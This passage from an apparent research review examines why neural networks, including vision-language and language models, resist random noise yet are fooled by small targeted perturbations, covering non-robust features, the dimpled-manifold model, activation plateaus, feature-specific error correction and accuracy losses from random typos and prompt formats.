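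The relationship between dimension and robustness reverses when the test uses random noise. Fort and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to CIFAR-10 images and tested WideResNets trained with many settings. The networks with higher-dimensional manifolds lost less accuracy and also did better on a benchmark of 15 common image corruptions. More training data raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. The two studies used different networks and different measures of dimension, so they do not contradict each other, but a high dimension does not indicate fragility in general.

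### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ within the budget:

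E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse the feature. Suppose that cat photographs tend to contain one faint texture and dog photographs another. A person would not notice the textures, but a network trained only for accuracy can learn to use them because they help predict the label. An attacker can then replace one texture with the other without visibly changing the animal. On this view, the boundary is close because the network relies on features that small changes can reverse.

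To test this, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label, then altered the image slightly so that a standard classifier predicted that label. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat" and carry a faint perturbation that made the classifier answer "cat". To a person, the labels looked random. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

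A stricter version gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. Learning from the visible content then led the network to wrong answers, so it could learn the right ones only from the perturbations. It still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with the earlier version and 64.4% with the stricter one.

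This is strong evidence that attacks can work by adding real information about the wrong class, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that fooled a classifier but from which a new network learned nothing useful.

The main objection is that these features may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built datasets containing mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. They trained image encoders on these datasets in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in masked patches, and by removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each encoder's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved when the same training method was used on ordinary images.

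On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

Li and colleagues also question a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on robust features alone produced a fairly robust classifier. When they tested one such classifier against a stronger set of attacks with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy fell to about 12%. Removing non-robust features from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

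This objection narrows the original claim without refuting it. A pattern can help predict labels even if it is useless for filling in missing patches, and a classifier that relies on it will still be vulnerable. It is uncertain how far the objection applies to vision-language models. The contrastive encoders in this study were trained without text, whereas CLIP's contrastive training matches images with captions, which carry much of the same information as labels.

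### A boundary that follows the photographs

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) start from the idea that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They propose that during training, the decision boundary first moves close to this surface and runs almost parallel to it, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

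In the dimpled-manifold account, natural images lie on something like a sheet of paper, with photographs of cats and dogs scattered across it. The boundary between the two classes is a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than a wall standing between the two groups. A tiny step down is therefore enough to move a cat photograph across the boundary. That step leads away from all natural images, which would explain why the perturbation doesn't look like a dog.

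Both phases were visible in small networks with two or three input dimensions. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. But the distance was already small before training, so the boundary did not have far to move.

In their main experiment, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. Attacks along the surface were about four to six times as long as unrestricted attacks, while attacks that had to leave it were at most 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

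That difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surface has few dimensions. Under the law that Fawzi and colleagues tested, an attack confined to any k random dimensions out of n must be √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one.

| Images | Dimensions of surface and space | Attack along the surface, relative to unrestricted | Prediction for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
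| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

For CIFAR-10, attacking along the surface was harder than attacking along a random set of directions of the same size, but for digits and ImageNet it was easier. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much of an ordinary attack lay along the surface. These results only weakly support the idea that networks are especially sensitive to changes that leave the surface.

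The estimate of the surface is also rough. The researchers report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while the unrestricted attacks were about 0.3 long, so directions measured at the reconstruction may differ from those at the original image.

The dimpled-manifold account offers another explanation for the relabelled-image experiment. Attacked cats lie just below the boundary and attacked dogs just above it. A new network trained on them with the wrong labels can separate the two groups with a boundary much like the original one, which puts ordinary cats on the correct side again. The experiment therefore does not distinguish between this account and non-robust features. Non-robust features more naturally explain why the same attack often works on different networks, a question Shamir and colleagues leave open.

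### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, compare the smallest targeted change that fools a neural network with the smallest that fools the best possible classifier for the same data. They argue that the gap between random and targeted changes is the wrong thing to explain, because even an ideal classifier withstands much larger random changes than targeted ones.

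One of their theorems uses inputs of the form x = Az, where z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the last entry is the label. A is a d-by-d matrix of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Changing only the label moves x by twice the last column of A, a distance of about 2√d. Any two inputs with different labels are separated by a distance proportional to √d, so a classifier that assigns each input the label of the nearest known input can tolerate changes of that order.

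A linear network that gives the exact label for every input is far more fragile. Its output must not depend on the other d − 1 entries of z, so its weights must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 columns of A. Only one direction satisfies this, and the last column typically extends about 1 unit along it. A change of about 2 units in that direction therefore reverses the answer for any d. When d is 10,000, changing the true label moves the input by about 200 units, a hundred times as far as the attack.

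Gao and colleagues call this *feature compression*, because the network uses only a small part of the long column that separates the classes. For non-linear networks, they measure compression by the angle θ between the gradient and the line from an input to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient's length stays roughly constant, the shortest attack is about |cos θ| times as long as that line.

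The theory predicted the results well on small artificial problems. In 18 linear networks with 12 input dimensions, the average |cos θ| was 0.36, against a prediction of 0.33. But the theorem depends on random data that varies in every dimension, and training on such data forces the network to ignore thousands of irrelevant directions. Natural images vary mainly in a few dimensions, so a network trained on them is not under the same constraint.

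The test on real photographs is too small to close that gap. It paired four pictures of English springer spaniels with the closest available pictures of Afghan hounds. The length of each attack was 6% to 7% of half the distance between the paired photographs, and the theory predicted 3% to 8%. However, all four attacks were almost the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that the length depended more on the attack's settings than on the distance to the boundary.

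Most of the cosines between the gradient and the line from spaniel to hound were smaller than 0.01, and two unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The gradient was therefore only weakly related to the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two photographs. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the classifier, because much of that difference comes from the background, pose and lighting, which a good classifier should ignore.

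## Trained language models absorb noise but respond to meaningful directions

Training may also make language models resistant to noise. In most of the trained models tested, changing an internal vector has little effect until the change reaches a certain size, and then the output shifts abruptly. Untrained models respond almost in proportion to the change. Whether trained models respond more strongly to meaningful directions is less certain. An early result supporting this largely disappeared when researchers used a better random control. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found a consistent but small effect.

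### More features than dimensions

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models usually assume that a model represents each concept it uses, or *feature*, as a direction in the residual stream. The vector at a token position, called an *activation*, is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present in the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) found that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. One network represented five features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

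Features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature also registers weakly on the others. In 1,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 3%. If 20 features are active, each with a strength of 1, an inactive feature appears to have a strength of about 0.14. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once.

Interference becomes a problem when a network computes with these features over many layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute logical combinations of features, such as whether two features are both present. Each layer can increase the interference it receives, so the error may grow exponentially with depth. If interference of 0.14 doubled at every layer, it would be stronger than a real feature after three layers.

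Their solution is to put an error-correcting layer between every two computing layers. This layer preserves the features but reduces their interference from up to ε to at most ε/c, where c is a large number. They proved that with these extra layers, a network of width d can carry out logical circuits with about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, if few features are active at once.

A threshold is the simplest picture of error correction. If a unit outputs 0 for any strength below 0.5 and 1 for any strength above it, it removes interference of 0.14 completely. The proof shows that error-correcting networks can exist, but not that training produces them. It also covers only features that are on or off, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real models probably use other kinds too.

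If language models do correct errors in this way, noise should affect them much less than a change along a feature. A random change spreads over all the features and leaves each one below its threshold. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 3.6% of its length along any given feature. Even among 20,000 features, the largest share would be about 16%. If every feature had the same threshold, noise would have to be about six times as long as a change along a single feature to cross it.

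The geometric account also predicts that random changes do less harm than targeted ones. If the model is nearly linear, the effect of a random change should be small and grow in proportion to the size of the change. If the model has thresholds, a random change should have almost no effect until it reaches a certain size, and then a sudden one.

### A plateau around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and changed the activation at the last position, just after the first layer. In the main test, they rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant, which separates the effect of direction from that of length. They measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when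 the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more.

The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear in a control that started from random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. (The covariance records how much the activations vary along each direction.)

The control is essential because KL divergence exaggerates plateaus. For small changes it grows with the square of the change, so even a linear model would appear flat at first. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by measuring the L2 distance between final-layer activations, which in a linear model would grow in proportion to the change. They made 1,000 perturbations from each kind of starting point and again found flatter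 plateaus around real activations than around random vectors.

A 40-degree rotation is a large change. It moves a vector by 68% of its length, which is about 38 units for a typical activation at this layer. Activations from unrelated texts are about 40 to 50 units apart. The figure varies, however. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations in a straight line towards random targets, the final layer changed fastest after 26 units on average.

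Heimersheim and Mendel also warned that the result might have a trivial explanation. Random vectors are unlike anything GPT-2 processed in training, and a model may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

### A better random control

Heimersheim and Mendel's second experiment tested whether GPT-2 responds differently to meaningful directions. They had no list of the model's true features, so they moved each activation towards the activation of an unrelated text. Such a change should combine a few hundred features, while a random change should combine thousands. The plateau was shorter in these directions than in random ones with matched covariance. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same gap: the fastest change came after about 21 units towards real activations and about 26 towards random ones.

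*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in this comparison. Moving from an activation x towards a target y means moving along y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. Removing part of x weakens the features the model is using for the current text, and this could do more harm than adding unrelated features.

They therefore built each direction from y − z, the difference between two vectors other than x. They applied changes of equal length to activations halfway through GPT-2 small and averaged the effect on next-token probabilities over about 2 million tokens of web text.

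| Direction of the change | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Random, equally likely to point anywhere | Weakest |
| Difference between two random vectors with matched covariance | Stronger |
| Difference between two real activations | Almost the same as for matched random vectors |
| From the original activation towards a random or real one | Stronger than the corresponding difference without the original |

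Without x, real activations had almost no advantage over random vectors with the same covariance. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying he had become less confident in the result on sensitive directions. The correction does not affect the plateaus, because the plateau experiment applied the same kind of random change to both real and random starting points.

The matched random vectors had a larger effect than Gaussian noise with no preferred direction because they vary most in the directions where real activations vary most. Gaussian noise puts much of its length into directions that the model rarely uses. Much of GPT-2's apparent sensitivity to meaningful directions was therefore sensitivity to high-variance directions.

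*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to show that, from the third layer of GPT-2 onwards, the model's error changed faster along differences between real activations than along random directions, even when the random directions had adjusted covariance. This does not contradict Lee and Heimersheim's result, because gradients measure the response to a vanishingly small change, while Lee and Heimersheim averaged the effect of much larger ones.

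Olmo and colleagues also found that the effect of a change could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. The gradient predicted these effects fairly well, especially for small changes in later layers. On a perfectly flat plateau the gradient would be zero, so GPT-2's plateaus are better described as regions of low sensitivity. They seem to be weaker in later layers.

### Stable regions appear during training

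A plateau could come from the design of a transformer instead of its training. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this by comparing versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. They took the activations A and B of two unrelated texts after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in 50 steps:

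A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1

At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activation had moved from the starting one. They did this for 1,000 pairs of ten-token extracts from books, using OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion.

In models with random weights, the output moved almost in proportion to α. As training progressed, the curves flattened near both texts and jumped more steeply between them. The jump was also steeper in larger models. The steepening levelled off earlier in training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

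Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas *stable regions*. In two-dimensional slices through the space of activations, an untrained OLMo-7B showed a smooth blend between three texts, while the trained model showed distinct regions. As training continued, the borders between regions sharpened, and some regions seemed to split in two.

The regions may correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, the researchers compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", which calls for a different next word. Between these two prompts' activations, the output stayed flat and then jumped. Between those of a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly, as if both activations lay in one region. This comparison used only three pairs of each kind, but a larger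 analysis also linked similar texts to smoother curves. The distinction was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

Stable regions are much larger than the pieces on which a piecewise-linear network is exactly linear. A path between two different texts usually crossed one border between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of internal units switched sign along the way.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. They moved between the activations of two texts that differed only in their last token and recorded the response at every later layer. For pairs with a plateau, each layer made the plateau flatter and the jump steeper. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

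They then held parts of the model constant along the path. Fixing the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the outputs of the attention layers made little difference. Attention could in principle have produced plateaus too, because softmax pushes low scores towards zero and high ones towards one. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations, had almost the same plateaus.

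These results fit the error-correction explanation, since feed-forward layers contain units that respond only weakly to input below a threshold. They also fit any other explanation in which those units keep similar inputs together and separate different ones.

### Testing single directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for a more specific sign of error correction. If a model has a separate threshold for each feature, a change along one feature should have more effect than an equally long change split between two features. They call this *feature-specific error correction*.

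Their test rotates an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a, so the rotation doesn't change the activation's length. The main experiments rotated activations from 30 short web texts after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over the texts.

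The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the researchers found the largest movement each direction could produce and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive crossed it almost immediately.

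They then mixed the two directions in different proportions, after making them perpendicular:

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

At φ = 0 the change lies entirely along the first direction, and at 45 degrees it is an equal mixture. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions alone, the angles for the mixtures should satisfy

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

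This is the equation of a *superellipse*, and the researchers chose the exponent p that best fit the measured angles. With p = 2, the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and mixtures break the plateau as easily as the pure directions. As p rises, the curve approaches a rectangle, and mixtures need a larger change to break the plateau. In the limit, each direction has its own threshold, which doesn't depend on the other direction.

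The equation divides each direction's contribution by the sine of its own plateau-breaking angle, so a direction gets a high p only if it is more sensitive than its mixtures.

An exponent of 2 rules out error correction for features in superposition, because the response then depends on a quadratic form, dᵀMd, where the matrix M has only as many independent sensitive directions as the model has dimensions. For example, if five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, any quadratic form that is equally sensitive to all five feature directions is equally sensitive to every other direction. An exponent above 2 avoids this limit.

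#### Six kinds of direction

The researchers tested three kinds of direction that might be features. *Contrastive* directions are average differences between the activations of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, one for each of 14 concepts (including wealth, tense and honesty), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. *SAE* directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *MELBO* directions come from an optimiser that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on a later layer.

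They compared these with three controls. *PCA* directions are those along which activations vary most. *Random* directions are equally likely to point anywhere. *Random-difference* directions are the strictest control, because the researchers built them in the same way as contrastive directions but from unrelated texts. They therefore share the covariance of real activations without representing any one concept, and computing them doesn't involve subtracting the original activation.

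| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The result for contrastive directions is solid. Their interval lies well above those of all three controls, and p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers turned the directions towards random ones. p also stayed above 2 in five other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Yi 1.5 9B, Aya Expanse 8B and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. Across these models and several changes of layer, threshold and measure, the mean ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. The results for the other two kinds are less certain, because the MELBO interval overlaps those of the controls and the researchers tested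 SAE directions only in Gemma-2-9B.

The rotations also changed Gemma's writing to match the concepts. When the researchers asked it to continue a sentence about meeting someone, it wrote about a man without money for food after a rotation towards poverty, and about a homeless woman after a rotation towards a mixture of poverty and femininity.

In *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), an earlier post on the same line of research, contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random-difference directions in three models. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. This need not conflict with their later p of 2.28, because the two tests measure different things. A direction can need a large rotation to break the plateau and still be more effective than its mixtures. The two experiments also chose their SAE directions differently.

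Another unexplained discrepancy is that Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main results come from plateaus in a Gemma model.

#### How large the effect is

An exponent of p = 2.3 is only slightly above 2. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, an equal mixture of them must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either one alone to have the same effect. The extra length is about 5% for p = 2.3 and 12% for p = 3, and it approaches 41% as p grows.

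The advantage grows when a change is spread over more directions. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions. If the same equation held for an equal mixture of that many perpendicular, equally sensitive directions, the mixture would have to be 1.7 times as long as a change along one of them to have the same effect. By comparison, the √d law gives a ratio of about 60 between the lengths of random noise and the best attack on a flat boundary. Separate thresholds of this strength could explain only a small part of that gap.

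Most of it would have to come from large differences in sensitivity between directions, which p excludes by design. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions did have up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this in an artificial network with known features. It had 1,024 units and had to remove noise from 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models.

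The artificial network shows that the test detects error correction where it exists, but it does not rule out other causes of a higher p. The network also differs from a language model in its depth, units and on-or-off features. With an exponent of 3.4, the mixture of 3,584 directions would have to be 5.4 times as long, which would protect much more against noise.

A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. When the researchers searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. These experiments are preliminary, and the researchers have not published the details.

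### Whether the results require superposition

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that both of its findings would follow even without superposition. A model that performs well must give similar answers to similar texts, so its output should change little near real activations. Good performance doesn't require the same stability around vectors that no text produces. If the model also reads information along particular directions, changes along those directions will affect its output more than random changes, which are nearly perpendicular to them.

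Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether superposition was present, but replied that good performance does not explain how a model stays stable. Something inside the network must still reduce the effect of small changes. The final conversion to probabilities did not fully explain the plateaus either, because the difference between real and random directions disappeared when he changed activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second.

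The later work on exponents is evidence that models treat certain directions separately, but it does not settle the dispute. The result is consistent with computation in superposition but does not require it. A network with fewer features than dimensions would also have a p above 2 if each feature had its own threshold, and the 33 contrastive directions would fit into Gemma's 3,584 dimensions without superposition.

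Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves offer two other explanations for the plateaus. The model might have learned a general robustness in training that is unrelated to interference between features. Or real activations might lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and later layers might move slightly displaced activations back towards it. Hänni and colleagues also call the plateaus in GPT-2 only weak evidence for error correction.

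Some of the resistance to noise may not require thresholds. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) measures how strongly the output of Gemma-2-2B responds, on average, to small changes in each direction halfway through the model. A small number of directions account for most of the effect. If 100 of the model's 2,304 dimensions accounted for all of it, isotropic Gaussian noise would have only about a fifth of its length in those dimensions.

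This concentration also seems to come from training. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compares each layer's response before and after training, and finds that training narrows the response into a "dimensional bottleneck". This would explain why plain noise has less effect than noise with matched covariance. It cannot by itself explain a flat response followed by a jump, because a linear response grows steadily in every direction.

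### From internal vectors to pixels and token embeddings

All these experiments changed activations inside language models, usually at a single token position, so applying the results to noise in pixels or token embeddings is an inference.

Extending the finding to token embeddings requires a smaller inference, because noise added to them passes through every layer that could reduce its effect. But this noise usually changes every position at once, and attention can combine those changes.

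Pixel noise passes through an image encoder and, in many models, a projector before it reaches the language model. By then it may no longer point in a random direction. The encoder could turn independent pixel changes into a change along a few sensitive directions, and there would then be no reason to expect the language model to absorb it. Yu and colleagues found that noise damaged image features more than multiple-choice answers. This is consistent with the language model absorbing part of the disturbance, but the answer format could also explain it.

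The experiments also give only indirect evidence about attacks. None of them computed a perturbation that made a model answer wrongly and checked whether it pointed along the model's features. MELBO directions come closest to an attack, because an optimiser chose them for their effect, and they had the lowest average exponent of the three kinds of candidate feature.

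## The case that random changes do more harm than the contrast suggests

Noise spread evenly over thousands of coordinates rarely changes a model's answer, but many random changes in ordinary use have a different structure. A typo can replace whole tokens, and moving a camera changes almost every pixel in a coordinated way. These changes are random in that nobody chooses them using knowledge of the model, yet they can lower accuracy by tens of percentage points.

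### Random formats and typos in three language models

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. They took 200 examples from each task and made 400 random variants of each example, 200 with format changes and 200 with text changes. Format changes altered only the template, for example by turning "Sentence 1:" into "Sentence [I]-". Text changes added invisible characters, markup or keyboard typos at random places in the prompt. A human reader would give the same answer to every variant of an example.

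The table averages their results for individual tasks, in percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy). The last two columns show the effect of a correction described below.

| Model | Change | Tasks | Loss from the change | Regained on changed prompts | Effect on original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 6 | 22.9 | 13.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 5 | 17.0 | 16.1 | −2.7 |
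| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 8 | 15.4 | 10.6 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 6 | 17.7 | 11.1 | −13.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 7 | 23.0 | 11.2 | −11.4 |

The largest loss was 55 points, when Llama answered multiple-choice questions in random formats.

These averages overstate the typical harm, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes lowered the score by more than 1% and the model scored at least 70% on the original prompts. They also report how format changes affected Llama on 24 tasks, including ones that this filter removed. The average loss across the 24 is 6.4 points and the median is 2.6. Random formatting can do severe damage, but only on some tasks. Scores rose on eight, and four account for nearly three quarters of all the points lost.

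The scoring may also exaggerate the damage. Zhou and colleagues took the first generated token as the model's answer, so a model could lose the point by starting its reply in an unexpected way. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much the scoring method can matter. They gave Gemma-2-9B a set of science questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

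Scoring is probably not the whole explanation. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen write out its answers in full. Random text changes lowered its score by 34.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 35.9 points on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

### How noise can shift the average

Zhou and colleagues trace much of the harm to *perturbation-induced bias*. Let M(x) be one of the model's internal or output values for the input x, and let δ be a random change. The value moves by

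f(x, δ) = M(x + δ) − M(x)

and the bias is the average of f over many draws of δ. When the bias is zero, noise only scatters the value around its original position. Otherwise, noise also moves the centre of the scatter.

Even noise that averages to zero can shift the average output. For example, some units return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input to such a unit is 0, changes of +1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and 0, so the average output rises from 0 to 0.5. In a linear model the two changes would cancel out, which is why the √d argument for flat boundaries doesn't include this effect.

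Noise that shifts a model's scores in one direction can do far more damage than noise that only scatters them. Suppose an answer is correct as long as a score stays above zero. The score starts at 2, and noise scatters it with a standard deviation of 1, so about 2% of draws give a wrong answer. If the noise also lowers the average score by 3, the error rate rises to 84%. With a flat boundary and noise that averages to zero, the error rate could never exceed 50%. A shift in the other direction would make errors less likely, which may be why some of Llama's scores rose.

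To describe the combined effect of shift and scatter, Zhou and colleagues define a *robustness radius* ε. With probability at least 1 − φ, the value moves by no more than ε on any of m examples, so a smaller radius is better. Their first formula is

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

C is the largest bias on any example, n is the number of input coordinates, and c is the most that any coordinate can change. The Lipschitz constant γ is the fastest rate at which M can change with distance. The second term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Changing one coordinate moves f by at most 2cγ, so if the coordinates vary independently, f is unlikely to be far from its average. The logarithm comes from adding the chances of failure over all m examples.

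In the formula, bias adds directly to the radius, but the formula is too loose to be very informative about real models. A change within these limits has an L2 length of at most c√n, so by the definition of γ it can move the value by at most cγ√n, even if an attacker chooses it. The formula's second term is always larger than cγ√n, and is about four times as large with the 70 examples and φ = 0.05 that the researchers used.

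Their second formula uses V, the largest variance of f on any example, instead of γ:

ε = C + √(Vm/φ)

This one follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its average. It suits text edits better because it doesn't require the coordinates to vary independently. With the same m and φ, its second term equals about 37 standard deviations.

### Correcting the shift

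If noise moves a value by a predictable amount, subtracting that amount should undo some of the damage. Zhou and colleagues first tried subtracting a constant b from each answer's score. On tasks with two possible answers, they looked for a constant that improved both the radius and the accuracy on changed prompts, and found one in only 7 of 23 combinations of model, task and kind of change. A single constant is evidently too crude, probably because the shift varies from input to input.

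They then let the correction depend on the prompt:

b(x) = w · x + β

where x now stands for the model's final internal features. They fitted w and β by regression on original and changed versions of the same prompts, without using the correct answers. This correction regained more than half of the lost accuracy in five of the six rows of the table and almost half in the sixth. However, it also lowered accuracy on the original prompts. For text changes, Llama gained 11.1 points on changed prompts and lost 13.4 on original ones, so the correction would pay off only if most prompts contained such changes.

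The results are good evidence that random edits disturb a model in a partly predictable way. They are weaker evidence that a shift in the average, or bias, is the main cause, because the correction can subtract a different amount for each variant and so reduce the scatter too. The correction shrank the second radius by an average of 46% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of change. If it removed only bias, an 80% reduction would require the original bias to be about 150 times the standard deviation, which is implausible.

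In the test with full answers, Zhou and colleagues corrected the model's internal vector along a single direction, chosen to capture the disturbance. At an early layer, this recovered 63% to 69% of the lost score on GSM8K, but at layer 32 it lowered the score further. Random text edits therefore seem to push the model's early internal vectors in largely the same direction.

### Why a random edit of text is not a random direction

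These losses look hard to reconcile with the results of Sutton and colleagues, whose image classifiers usually withstood noise several times the size of a successful attack. Qinghua Zhou and Ivan Tyukin worked on both papers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension. In each of their tasks, the model's features vary mainly along four or five principal components (the directions of greatest variation), whereas the two-ball theorems assume data that fill many dimensions.

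That explanation is incomplete, because low-dimensional data make noise harmful only if the noise also lies along the data's few directions. Noise spread evenly over Llama's 4,096 feature dimensions would still have little of its length along five particular directions. If both the noise and the gradient lay within those five directions, the √d law implies that harmful noise would be about twice as long as the best attack, compared with 64 times as long for noise spread over every dimension.

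Random edits of text can easily cause such a concentrated disturbance, because they choose characters at random rather than directions in embedding space. One wrong letter can break a familiar word into several fragments, each with its own learned embedding, and push every later token to a new position. At each altered position, the change is the difference between two token embeddings, so it is large and follows the directions in which embeddings vary. Gaussian noise is also equally likely to shift an embedding in either of two opposite directions, so its average is zero. Typos in clean text lack this symmetry, so the average change they cause need not be zero, even before the network processes it.

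Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found a shared direction of this kind. They put five types of typing error into Korean exam questions, altering up to 25% of the syllables at random, and accuracy fell by up to 10 points. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise questions with typos from a model's internal vectors, using three types of error, and tested it on a fourth type in new questions. Given one clean question and one with typos, it would correctly pick the one with typos 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. If typos only scattered the vectors evenly around their original positions, a linear classifier would do little better than guessing.

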